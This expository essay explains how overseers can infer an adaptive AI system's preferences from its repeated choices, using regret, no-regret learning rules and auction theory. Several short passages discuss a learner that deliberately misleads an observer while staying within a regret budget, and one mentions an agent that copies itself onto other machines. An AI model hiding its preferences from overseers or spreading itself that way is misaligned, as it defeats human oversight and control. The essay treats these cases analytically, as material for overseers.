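# Learning an adaptive AI system's preferences from its repeated choices, and what a regret budget secures

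## Repeated choices, learning rules and regret

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it chooses. Economists have studied it since the 1930s as revealed preference. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Both traditions mostly assume that the agent already knows, at least approximately, which option is best for it. An AI system that learns as it goes doesn't fit that assumption. Its choices change with experience, so each choice reflects its history as well as its preferences, and inferring the preferences requires a way to separate the two.

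### The setting

Suppose an operator's AI agent picks one of two job queues, A or B, at the start of every hour. The operator wants to know which kind of work the agent prefers, and by how much, and can attach a bonus to either queue. In general there are T rounds and k options. In each round the overseer (here the operator) sets the terms, meaning the options on offer and any payment attached to them. The system picks an option and receives a payoff, which is its own utility for that option plus the payment. Its learning rule then determines the next pick from the record of past picks and payoffs. The overseer sees the pick but not the payoff, because the payoff includes the utility that the overseer is trying to find out.

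Published versions of this setting differ in how much power the overseer has. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a "principal" chooses a payment for every option in every round and also sends the system a signal. The system sees the signal but not the payment, and is paid after it chooses. It may initially know no more about its own utilities than the principal does. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a "predictor" only watches a sequence of actions and tries to infer the rewards behind them. The predictor is an AI and the learner is a person, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers, but the definitions work equally well when a person is learning an AI's preferences.

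For each option, the mathematics requires only a number that the learning rule responds to, so calling that number a "utility" need not imply anything about an inner life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes one camp that holds that preferences are states of mind and that machines lack such states, though even this camp allows that a machine's behaviour may look like choice guided by a ranking. Functionalists identify preferences by the role they play in producing behaviour.

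### Why a pick need not reveal a preference

Under the simplest rule of revealed preference, X counts as at least as good as Y if the chooser ever picks X when Y is available. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice in this way, without reference to mental states. The approach includes a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a chooser who takes X when Y is available should never take Y and reject X from another menu that contains both.

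The best-known objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. A student picks a degree by guessing where it will lead, and the guess may be wrong. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. Even if that conclusion goes too far, the objection matters for a learning system, because its estimates of its own payoffs are sure to be wrong at first. If the agent picks queue B because it has never tried A, its choice is little evidence of how the two compare.

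In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel (2024) prove that a single fixed ranking can explain a dated list of choices only if the same option is picked every time a menu appears and the picks satisfy a consistency axiom somewhat stronger than Samuelson's. A learner that picks B on Monday and A on Tuesday from the same menu fails this test, even if its ranking never changed. Ferreira and Gravel address this by labelling each option as tried or untried and applying the test to the labelled menus. This works for a chooser that discovers its taste for an option on the first trial, which is a demanding assumption when payoffs vary from round to round.

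Waiting for the choices to settle doesn't solve the problem either. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 online participants spend a budget on fictional fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value in money, but participants saw only a noisy estimate of it until they bought a unit. They reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds. Choices then became stable, but some fruits remained untried, and the losses from not knowing their values levelled off above zero. Participants also ended up too pessimistic on average, because buying a fruit corrected an overestimate, but an underestimate kept them from buying it. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) explains more generally that trying something new means forgoing something else, so for some goods the learning never happens. Because the experiment assigned people their tastes, it is evidence about sampling,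 not about whether real tastes are fixed. The sampling problem should worry an overseer, because a system whose choices are steady may still be wrong about what serves it best.

An overseer could avoid these problems with an exact model of how the system learns, but usually nobody has one. The overseer can instead assume only that the system learns tolerably well overall, and regret is the standard measure of how well it learns.

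### Regret, worked through

Write $u_t(a)$ for the payoff that option $a$ offers in round $t$, payment included, and $a_t$ for the option the system picks. Its regret over T rounds is

$$R(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t).$$

Regret is what the best single option would have earned if the system had picked it every time, minus what the system earned. Suppose the system's utility is 4 for queue A and 1 for queue B, and the operator adds a bonus of 5 to B in every second round.

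| Round | Bonus on B | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Pick | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | A | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | A | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | A | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | B | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 24 | 21 | | 20 |

Always picking A would have earned 24 and the agent earned 20, so its regret is 4, or two thirds of a unit per round. The operator sees only the bonus column and the pick column. Two of the agent's three picks of B came in rounds where B carried no bonus, so an operator who read the picks naively would infer a preference for B that the agent doesn't have.

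Regret compares a system with a fixed option, so a system that switches between options can have negative regret. An agent that picked B in the bonus rounds and A in the others would have earned 30, for a regret of −6. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that if a system has regret −K against every option, we can infer nothing about its behaviour over the next K rounds. If payoffs are scaled so that one round adds at most 1 to its regret, the system could choose badly in all K rounds and its regret would still not rise above zero.

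The formula also calculates what "always A" would have earned under the bonuses the operator actually offered, although an operator who had seen only A might have offered different ones. This is the wrong comparison for a system that thinks ahead about the operator's reactions.

### Exponential weights

The standard example of a learning rule with small regret is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. In the version that Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, presents, every option starts with a weight of 1. After each round the rule multiplies the weight of option $a$ by $(1+\epsilon)^{u_t(a)/h}$, where $h$ is the largest possible payoff and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. The system then picks at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights:

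$$p_t(a) = \frac{(1+\epsilon)^{U_{t-1}(a)/h}}{\sum_{b}(1+\epsilon)^{U_{t-1}(b)/h}},$$

where $U_{t-1}(a)$ is the total that option $a$ would have paid up to then. The rule needs to know after each round what every option would have paid, including those it passed over.

This example updates the weights twice using the payoffs in the table, with $h = 6$ and a very fast learning rate of $\epsilon = 1$. In round 1 the agent is equally likely to pick either queue. The payoffs are 4 for A and 1 for B, so A's weight becomes $2^{4/6} \approx 1.59$ and B's becomes $2^{1/6} \approx 1.12$, which gives the agent a 59% chance of picking A in round 2. In round 2 the payoffs are 4 for A and 6 for B. A's weight rises to $1.59 \times 1.59 \approx 2.52$ and B's to $1.12 \times 2 \approx 2.24$, so the chance of picking A drops to 53%. Round 3 has no bonus, and A is worth four times as much to the agent as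 B, but the agent still picks B with probability 47% because the bonus in round 2 raised B's weight.

The randomness matters. Hartline shows that a deterministic rule can always do badly: let the environment pay 0 on whatever the rule is about to pick and 1 on everything else, and the rule earns nothing while some fixed option earns at least half the maximum. For exponential weights he proves that expected earnings are at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times those of the best fixed option, minus $(h/\epsilon)\ln k$. The best option can't earn more than $hT$, so expected regret is at most $\epsilon h T + (h/\epsilon)\ln k$. A high learning rate makes the first term large and a low one makes the second large. They are equal at $\epsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, which gives

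$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le 2h\sqrt{T \ln k}.$$

With two options and payoffs between 0 and 1, that comes to about 17 over 100 rounds and about 167 over 10,000, so the regret per round falls from 0.17 to 0.017.

Many systems learn only the payoff of the option they picked (the "bandit" setting). The usual adaptation, Exp3, divides each observed payoff by the probability of the pick that produced it, which makes the estimates right on average. It also picks at random in a small share of rounds. The regret bound rises to $2.63\,h\sqrt{T k \ln k}$, or about 310 in the 10,000-round example. The random picks continue throughout and carry no information about what the system prefers.

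### No-regret and its stricter relatives

A learning rule is *no-regret* if its total regret grows more slowly than T whatever the sequence of payoffs, so that regret per round goes to zero. The total may still rise forever, so the name is slightly misleading. Hartline calls the condition a relaxed notion of rationality. A chooser that always picks its best option satisfies it, and so do many simple algorithms that know nothing at the start. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) apply the condition to advertisers who bid repeatedly for space beside search results. They assume only that regret is small, without specifying which algorithm produces the bids. Economists had usually assumed instead that each advertiser's bids were already the best response to everyone else's.

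*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) defines regret separately for a recorded history, for an algorithm (averaged over its random choices) and for two algorithms playing each other. An overseer has only one recorded history. If the system randomises, a bound on its average regret carries over to that history only with high probability.

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. For each option, it measures how much more the system could have earned by switching to the best single alternative in every round where it used that option, and it adds up these gains. In the table, the agent picked A in rounds 2, 4 and 5 and earned 12, where B would have earned 13. It picked B in rounds 1, 3 and 6 and earned 8, where A would have earned 12. Swap regret is therefore 1 + 4 = 5, against an ordinary regret of 4. Hartline relays the intuition that a learner that uses different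 options at different times shows that it has some information about when each is good, and that low swap regret means it has made full use of that information.

The system often has information before it chooses, such as whether a bonus is on offer this hour. Researchers call this information a context and measure regret against the best choice for each context. If the agent in the table could see each bonus before choosing, its benchmark would be to choose A without a bonus and B with one. That benchmark earns 30, so the agent's regret would be 10. A simple way to keep this kind of regret low is to run a separate copy of the learning rule for each context. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), the context is the buyer's value for the item, which changes from round to round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues treat the principal's signal as the context and require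 regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for each signal separately.

Braverman and colleagues also define *mean-based* rules by how they choose instead of how well they perform. A rule is mean-based if it picks an option with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that option's past total trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and the usual variants of Exp3 are mean-based. With two options, 10,000 rounds and the learning rate derived above, an option that trails by 1,000 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being picked next. Mean-based rules give old payoffs the same weight as recent ones, and a seller who knows this can exploit it.

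### The regret budget

A *regret budget* is an upper limit on total regret, $R(T) \le f(T)$. Some authors state it per round, and multiplying by $T$ then gives the total.

The regret budget can be treated as an assumption the overseer makes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do. They call a learner $f(T)$-no-regret if its regret stays under $f(T)$, where $f$ grows more slowly than $T$, and ask what a predictor can recover from the actions alone. The overseer needs some reason to believe that a particular $f(T)$ holds. If the system is known to run exponential weights, the bound above provides one. Otherwise, the overseer must judge how competent the learner is. Nekipelov and colleagues avoid committing to a regret level by treating it as a second unknown alongside the value.

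Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar use the term "regret budget" itself, but with a different meaning. Their learner faces an opponent that is trying to infer its payoffs, which the learner tries to hide. The learner "may set a regret budget" and then act to frustrate the opponent's experiments while keeping its regret below that limit. Here the budget is the regret the learner can accept to stay hidden, for instance by picking B in a few rounds where A has the higher payoff.

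The same inequality applies whether a system errs out of ignorance or on purpose, but the mistakes tend to fall at different times. An ignorant system makes most of its mistakes early or just after the terms change, whereas a system that errs on purpose can do so whenever it would mislead most. A theorem that uses only $R(T) \le f(T)$ covers both, including deliberate deception, while one that assumes a mean-based rule covers only systems that follow such a rule. I think this broader coverage is the best argument for so weak an assumption.

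Regret is measured in the system's own utility. If the agent's utility were 1 for A and 4 for B, with the same six picks and the same bonuses, always picking B would have earned 39. The agent would have earned 20, so its regret would be 19 instead of 4. An overseer who trusts a budget of 10 can therefore rule out these utilities. Inference is possible only because regret depends on the agent's utility, but this dependence also limits what an overseer can conclude about safety from a small budget. Low regret means that a system serves its own preferences well, whether or not those preferences are good for other people. For example, an agent that likes copying itself onto other machines, and does so at every opportunity, has zero regret.

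A regret budget also needs a scale, because doubling every payoff doubles the regret. A limit of 100 means little until the overseer fixes the range of the payoffs or ties them to a payment of known value. Adding the same constant to every option's payoff doesn't change the regret, which depends only on the differences between options. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore ask their principal to learn only those differences.

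### Sellers and overseers

Much of the theory comes from work on selling. In the model of Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, who picks from a menu of bids. The seller sets each bid's price and its chance of getting the item, and can change both every round. The buyer's payoff is its value for the item times the chance of getting it, minus the price. In our setting, the overseer is the seller and the system is the buyer, so a price is a negative payment to the system. Related papers assign these roles differently.

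| Work | Overseer's role | System's role | What the overseer sets | What the overseer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | Seller | Buyer | Prices and chances of getting the item | Revenue |
| Nekipelov and colleagues | Analyst with auction records | Advertiser | Nothing | The advertiser's value per click |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Principal | Agents | Payments and signals | The agents' utilities, then a chosen outcome |
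| Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar | Optimizer | Learner | Its own moves in a game | A high payoff for itself |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Predictor | Learner | Nothing | The reward function |

The analogy needs care in the last column, because a seller wants revenue while an overseer wants knowledge. In the selling model, the buyer's value changes at random every round and the seller already knows the odds, so the seller has nothing to learn. An overseer faces a fixed utility that it doesn't know, which is closer to the advertiser's value per click.

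These models also assume that a buyer values a dollar at exactly a dollar. An AI system may not value a bonus at its face amount, so an overseer who relies on payments has to establish separately how much the system values them.

A seller benefits when a buyer pays more than the item is worth to the buyer, and may set prices over time to cause this. But the same purchase misleads an overseer, because it suggests that the buyer values the item more than it does.

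## Why a learning buyer's choices can misstate its values

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman and colleagues study how much a seller can earn from a buyer that runs a no-regret learning rule. Their seller already knows how likely the buyer is to have each value and learns nothing from the purchases, so only revenue matters. The paper is still useful to an overseer because it shows in detail how a seller can vary the price to get a learning buyer to pay more than the item is worth to it.

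A lone buyer needs a learning rule because it doesn't know what the seller will charge. A startup may be the only bidder for ads beside search results for its own name, but the minimum price can still change between auctions under a formula the search engine keeps secret. The buyer in the model learns from experience which bids are profitable, but doesn't consider how its bids today might change tomorrow's prices.

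The seller's obvious strategy is to keep one price. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that in a single sale to a single rational buyer, no scheme earns more on average than the best fixed price. A no-regret buyer soon learns to buy when its value is above a fixed price and to decline when it is below, so the best fixed price earns about as much per round in repeated sales as it does in a single sale. It was not known whether a seller could earn more by varying the price.

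### Free for half the rounds, then expensive

Suppose the buyer's value varies randomly and is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The item is worth 1/2 to the buyer on average. A fixed price of 1/4 sells in every round, a price of 1/2 sells in half of them and a price of 1 sells in a quarter of them, so each price earns T/4 over T rounds, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

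The seller now offers two bids instead. A bid of 0 costs nothing and wins nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free in the first 600 rounds and costs 1 in the last 600. The buyer runs a mean-based rule such as exponential weights, with a separate copy for each value. Each copy compares the two bids by what they would have earned so far if every round had come with that value. Bidding 0 always has a total of zero, so the copy keeps bidding 1 for as long as the total for bidding 1 is positive. (A mean-based rule may waver when the two totals are close, but over many rounds this makes little difference.) In the second half, the total at value $v$ after $t$ rounds is

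$$U_t(v) = v\,\frac{T}{2} - (1-v)\left(t - \frac{T}{2}\right),$$

which reaches zero at $t = \frac{T}{2(1-v)}$.

| Value | Total for bidding 1 after round 600 | Change per round after that | Last purchase | Expected purchases at price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | Round 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | Round 1,200 | 150 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Round 1,200 | 150 |

At value 1/2, the free rounds build up a surplus of 300. Each later purchase costs 1 for an item worth 1/2, so the surplus lasts through all 600 expensive rounds. At value 1/4, the surplus is only 150 and each purchase loses 3/4, so the buyer stops after 200 expensive rounds, at round 800 or 2T/3. The buyer always pays between rounds 601 and 800, so the seller earns 200. After that, the buyer pays only when its value is 1/2 or 1, which happens in half of the remaining 400 rounds, so the seller earns another 200. The total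 is 400, or T/3, compared with 300 from the best fixed price.

Braverman and colleagues describe the stored surplus as negative regret. Halfway through, the buyer with value 1/2 has earned 300 more than it would have by always bidding 0, so it can lose 300 before it has any regret. By the end it has earned nothing, the same as if it had always bid 0, so its regret is zero. A buyer can therefore pay twice its value in half of all rounds and still stay within a regret budget of zero.

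An observer who takes each purchase at price 1 as proof of a value of at least 1 would be wrong in 250 of the 400 cases. Waiting for the choices to settle doesn't fix this, because in the last 400 rounds nobody changes their behaviour and half of the purchases still come from a buyer who values the item at 1/2.

The model draws values at random, but Braverman and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to three buyers with fixed values, one of whom arrives at random in each round. This version is closer to an overseer's problem. An observer following the buyer with value 1/2 would see it accept the item on every visit, even at a price of 1. Its last purchase shows only that its value is at least 1/2. An observer can learn more from the round in which a buyer stops, provided they know the learning rule and the full history of prices. Solving the formula above for $v$ gives $v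 = 1 - T/(2t)$, so a buyer that stops at round 800 has a value of 1/4.

Reversing the order of the prices produces the opposite mistake. If the item costs 1 in the first half and is free in the second, the total for bidding 1 at value 1/2 falls to −300 by the midpoint and returns to zero only in the last round. The buyer turns down a free item it values at 1/2, again with zero regret, and an observer would conclude that the buyer considers the item worthless.

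Bonuses have the same effect as low prices. The agent from the previous section has a utility of 4 for queue A and 1 for queue B. If the operator pays a bonus of 5 on B for 100 rounds, B's total ends up 200 ahead of A's. After the bonus stops, the lead shrinks by 3 per round, so a mean-based agent stays in B for about 67 more rounds. An operator who started recording the agent's "natural" choices as soon as the bonus ended would record the wrong preference.

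Braverman and colleagues argue that this behaviour looks foolish mainly to someone who knows how the prices will go. A buyer that has received the item for free 600 times can't tell whether the first few expensive rounds are the new norm or an anomaly. They concede that a more careful learner could do better.

### Extracting nearly the full value

With more options the seller can take almost everything. Let $V$ be the buyer's average value. For any fixed $\alpha > 0$, Braverman and colleagues construct a selling scheme that earns at least

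$$(1-\alpha)\,V\,T - o(T)$$

from any mean-based buyer, where $o(T)$ stands for a term that grows more slowly than T. The seller fixes all the prices before the first round, and the same prices work for every distribution of values.

The scheme uses a series of options that become free one after another. Each option gives nothing at first, then gives the item for free, and then gives it at a price of 1 until the end. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1,200 rounds, there are 22 options. The first is free for 120 rounds. When its price rises to 1, the second becomes free for 108 rounds, followed by the third for about 97.

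For a buyer with value 1/2, the first option has a total of 60 after round 120 and the second has zero. The first option then loses 1/2 per round and the second gains 1/2, so the first option's lead shrinks by 1 per round and the buyer pays full price for 60 rounds before it switches. It then gets the second option for free until the seller starts charging for that one, and the cycle repeats with a slightly shorter period. For a buyer with value $v$, the lead after round 120 is $120v$ and also shrinks by 1 per round, so the buyer pays for $120v$ rounds. The number of rounds a buyer pays for is therefore proportional to its value, even though the seller never learns that value. The buyer with value 1/2 receives the item in almost every round and pays about 540 in total for items worth 600 to it.

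The seller can't go much further than this, as Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) show in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*. A buyer can always bid 0 and earn zero, so a buyer with small regret can't have a total payoff far below zero. Revenue equals the value of the items sold minus the buyers' payoff, so it can exceed the full value by at most the buyers' regret. A regret budget therefore limits the buyer's net loss, but it doesn't guarantee the buyer any share of the gains from trade.

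Cai and colleagues also extend the extraction result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. This is harder because the seller must now give each item to the buyer who values it most, judging only by the option each buyer picks. In the first half of each phase, the seller holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy there, so each buyer builds up a surplus on the option that matches its value. In the second half, the seller adds a surcharge that brings the buyer's average gain for the phase close to zero. The prices the buyers accept are misleading, but the options they pick still rank them correctly by value. Cai and colleagues describe the auction as fairly impractical and present it as a benchmark.

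Both schemes require a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer rules out such bids from the start, a purchase at some price does show that its value is at least that high, as the naive observer assumed. But the seller can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring in. In another example from Braverman and colleagues, with the same three values, a bid of 1/2 wins the item for 1/2 in any round. A bid of 1/4 wins nothing in the first third of the rounds and wins the item for 1/4 afterwards. The seller earns 7T/24, or 350 over 1,200 rounds.

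The buyer with value 1 behaves most strangely in this example, because it keeps paying 1/2 to the end although the identical item has been on sale for 1/4 since round 400. The higher bid had already been accumulating gains for 400 rounds by then, and the lower bid's total gain catches up only in the last round. An observer who compared the two bids would conclude that the buyer prefers to pay more. For a single buyer that never overbids, the seller's best scheme is a minimum price that declines over time. Cai and colleagues show that this isn't always true with several buyers.

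The buyer's overall loss is less clear, because it depends on which fixed price the seller would otherwise have charged. In the first example, the buyer's expected payoff across all three values is 150. It would have been 300 at a fixed price of 1/4, 150 at 1/2 and zero at 1, and the seller is indifferent between these prices. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer could ever benefit from using an exploitable rule.

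### Learning rules that resist extraction

The buyer with value 1/2 had zero regret because the only alternatives it considered were "always bid 0" and "always bid 1". It would have earned 200 instead of zero by copying the buyer with value 1/4, who bid 1 until round 800 and 0 afterwards. At value 1/2, that policy earns 300 in the free rounds and loses 100 in the next 200 rounds.

Braverman and colleagues build a learning rule that accounts for this alternative. As before, the buyer runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret rule for each possible value. Each copy can choose any bid or do what the copy for a lower value would do in that round. For example, the copy for value 1/2 can do what the copy for value 1/4 would do. Because the underlying rule has low regret against all its options, the buyer can't do much worse than it would have by following the policy of a lower-value copy.

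This turns out to be exactly what the seller can't get around. Over the whole run, a buyer with value $v$ receives the item in some share $x(v)$ of the rounds and pays some average amount $p(v)$ per round. Low regret towards acting as if the value were $v' < v$ means that, up to a small error,

$$v\,x(v) - p(v) \;\ge\; v\,x(v') - p(v').$$

In the economics of one-off sales, this inequality is the condition under which a buyer with value $v$ gains nothing by claiming value $v'$. The option to bid 0 adds a second condition, that the buyer doesn't lose by taking part. By Myerson's theorem, no one-off scheme that meets these conditions earns more than the best fixed price, and Braverman and colleagues show that the same limit applies to the average over all rounds. The seller earns at most $MT + O(m\sqrt{FT})$, where $M$ is what the best fixed price earns per round, $m$ is the number of possible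 values and $F$ is the underlying rule's regret budget.

The first example violates the inequality. The buyer with value 1/2 received the item in every round and paid an average of 1/2 per round, for a payoff of zero. The buyer with value 1/4 received it in two thirds of the rounds and paid an average of 1/6 per round. The second deal would give a buyer with value 1/2 a payoff of 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 per round, so no scheme that relied on honest reports could have offered both deals.

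The construction resembles an older method for achieving low swap regret, and later work established that swap regret is the right measure for games in general. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most an opponent can earn per round by committing to one fixed (possibly random) action while the learner responds as well as it can. Hartline notes that an opponent can earn this much against any reasonable learning rule, since the rule will eventually learn the best response to a fixed opponent. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent facing a learner with no swap regret can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. If the learner has only two options, ordinary no-regret is enough. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that from any sequence of payoffs on which a learning rule has swap regret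 $R$, one can build a game in which an opponent beats the Stackelberg value by at least $R/2$ in total. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that no learning rule does better in the long run than a no-swap-regret rule against every possible opponent.

The first example is consistent with these results, even though the buyer had only two bids and the seller still beat the best fixed price, because the buyer's value varies. A plan for this buyer specifies a bid for each of three values, so there are eight possible plans, not two. Ordinary swap regret, measured separately at each value, is zero throughout the example. At value 1/2, for instance, replacing every bid of 1 with a bid of 0 would have left the buyer's total at zero. If the seller knows that the value is always 1/2, it has no extra revenue to gain, because a fixed price just under 1/2 already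 earns nearly the full value.

Low swap regret limits what an opponent can gain, but it doesn't ensure that individual choices reflect preferences, so an overseer should be careful about relying on it to infer preferences from choices. For example, a buyer with a fixed value of 1/2 and zero swap regret can still pay 1 in every round of the expensive half.

A simpler defence now exists for auctions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any no-regret rule can limit the seller's revenue to Myerson's benchmark if the buyer applies it to a different set of options. The buyer learns what share of its values to assign to each bid, rather than a separate bid for each value. For example, it might bid 0 for the lowest 60% of its values and 1 for the highest 40%. After each round, the buyer calculates how its expected payoff would change if it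 gave each bid a slightly larger share, and gives the learning rule these rates of change as if they were payoffs.

The three values from the first example show why this helps, although Zhao's theorem assumes a continuous range of values. With two bids, shifting weight towards bidding 0 affects only the buyer at the threshold, the lowest value that still bids 1. In the free half, everybody bids 1, so the threshold is 1/4. Each free round adds only 1/4 to bidding 1's lead over bidding 0, and the lead reaches 150 by round 600. In the expensive half, the lead shrinks by 3/4 per round and runs out at round 800. The threshold then quickly rises past 1/2, because the buyer with value 1/2 has no separate surplus. Only the buyer with value 1 keeps bidding 1. The seller earns 200 up to round 800 and 100 afterwards, for a total of 300, the same as the best fixed price earns.

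Zhao's proof generalises this calculation. Zhao compares each round's auction with an imaginary one that allocates the item in the same way but charges prices that make honesty optimal. The difference in revenue equals what the learning rule would have gained in that round by putting all its weight on bidding 0. Over all rounds, these gains total at most the rule's regret, and the imaginary auction can't earn more than Myerson's benchmark. With exponential weights, $n$ bidders and $K$ steps between the lowest and highest bid, the seller's total revenue is at most the benchmark plus $O(n\sqrt{T\log K})$. For the rule of Braverman and colleagues, the extra term grows like $T^{3/4}$.

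Exponential weights is thus exploitable when a buyer runs a separate copy for each value but robust when the buyer runs it over shares of values. To tell whether others can exploit a system, one has to know which options its learning algorithm compares as well as which algorithm it uses. Zhao's method requires that the bidder know the distribution of its own values and see after each round what every bid would have won and cost. It also requires that a higher bid never reduce the chance of winning and that a bid of 0 cost nothing.

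### What an opponent gains by knowing the rule

How much an opponent can extract also depends on whether its gain is the learner's loss, as it always is in a zero-sum game. *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, one of three 2026 papers by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, uses the example of penalty kicks, where the kicker and goalkeeper each choose a side and one benefits at the other's expense. If the goalkeeper follows a known learning rule, the kicker can plan around it.

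In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) give an exact identity for the kicker's surplus, which is what the kicker earns beyond the value that perfect play would guarantee. The surplus equals the goalkeeper's regret minus a penalty that grows as the kicker's average mix of sides departs from a safe one. The penalty is never negative, so the surplus can't exceed the regret, and a regret budget therefore limits exploitation in this setting. Against the two-option exponential-weights learner of the previous section, the kicker could gain at most 0.017 per round over 10,000 rounds.

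Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show that an opponent can collect a surplus of the same order as this limit. They study a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights, with a constant learning rate $\eta$, and find two sources of surplus:

- An opponent who simply repeats a safe strategy earns a surplus proportional to $1/\eta$ while the learner is still finding out which of its options are bad. If none of its options are bad against that strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, this surplus is zero.
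- An opponent who alternates between two strategies earns a surplus proportional to $\eta T$, because the learner is always adjusting to the previous move.

A slow learner is vulnerable to the first method, and a fast learner to the second. The learner does best with a learning rate $\eta$ around $1/\sqrt{T}$, where the effect of each method is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The same trade-off sets the learning rate in the standard regret bound.

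Noise doesn't reliably protect the learner, even if it makes the learner harder to predict. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* adds random errors to the learner's record of past payoffs and lets its learning rate fall over time. Against this learner, a fixed strategy chosen without regard to the number of rounds earns only a bounded surplus, however long the game lasts. But alternating strategies still earn a surplus of order $\sqrt{T}$ under the usual learning rate, proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, even if the opponent can't observe the noise. This result requires that the learner's choices still respond to small changes in its record.

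Selling isn't a zero-sum game, because an item can be worth something to the buyer and nothing to the seller. Outside zero-sum games, the learner's regret doesn't limit the opponent's gain, which can grow in proportion to T. The interaction between an overseer and a system usually isn't zero-sum either, since what the overseer learns or saves need not equal what the system loses.

The best plan against a learner can be hard to compute in such games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. This holds even if the opponent knows the learning rule exactly and may randomise in every round. The proof constructs games in which a profitable sequence of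 moves encodes a large set of points in a network with no two connected, and finding such a set is known to be hard. In zero-sum games, by contrast, an opponent who picks the best reply to the learner's current probabilities comes within the learner's regret of the optimum.

This hardness offers a system little protection in practice. It concerns the worst case, in games that grow with the number of rounds and have exactly specified payoffs. An opponent can also do a lot of damage without the best plan. In the scheme of Braverman and colleagues, the seller takes nearly all of a buyer's value with a price list that can be written down in advance.

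A regret budget alone therefore does not protect a system from exploitation. It guarantees that the system won't end up much worse off than if it had declined every offer, and in a zero-sum game it also limits the opponent's gain. The buyer with value 1/2 met a budget of zero but gained nothing over 1,200 rounds, while a fixed price of 1/4 would have given it a gain of 300. Protecting the buyer requires another property of the learning rule, such as low regret compared with acting as if its value were lower, and an overseer can't infer that property from the budget.

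The budget still constrains the record as a whole, because a buyer with zero regret can never pay more than its value on average. The buyer with value 1/2 made purchases at price 1 that overstated its value, but it paid 600 for 1,200 items in total, an average of 1/2 each.

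## Inferring a value from choices with small regret

The limit on what a zero-regret buyer can pay also lets an observer who doesn't know the buyer's value put a lower bound on it. If a buyer with zero regret has paid 600 for 1,200 items, its value per item must be at least 1/2. This inference compares the buyer's record only with never buying. Nekipelov and colleagues compare the record with every fixed bid the buyer could have used and keep all the values consistent with those comparisons.

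### One inequality for each alternative

Suppose the buyer has a fixed value $v$ and bids $b_t$ in round $t$. A bid of $z$ in that round would have won the item with probability $x_t(z)$, at an expected cost of $p_t(z)$. If the buyer had bid $z$ in every round, its average allocation and average payment would have changed by

$$\Delta x(z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[x_t(z)-x_t(b_t)\big], \qquad \Delta p(z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[p_t(z)-p_t(b_t)\big].$$

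Its average payoff would have changed by $v\,\Delta x(z) - \Delta p(z)$. If the buyer's regret per round is at most $r$, no such switch gains more than $r$, so

$$v\,\Delta x(z) - \Delta p(z) \le r \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The observer calculates both changes from the record, so $v$ and $r$ are the only unknowns. The *rationalizable set* contains every pair $(v, r)$ that satisfies all the inequalities. Hartline gives the current statement of the method in his 2026 review, with the signs reversed because he subtracts the alternative from the observed play.

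If an alternative wins more often than the buyer did, the buyer's value is at most $(\Delta p + r)/\Delta x$, because with a higher value, its regret at not having chosen that alternative would exceed $r$. The same expression is a lower limit on the value if the alternative wins less often.

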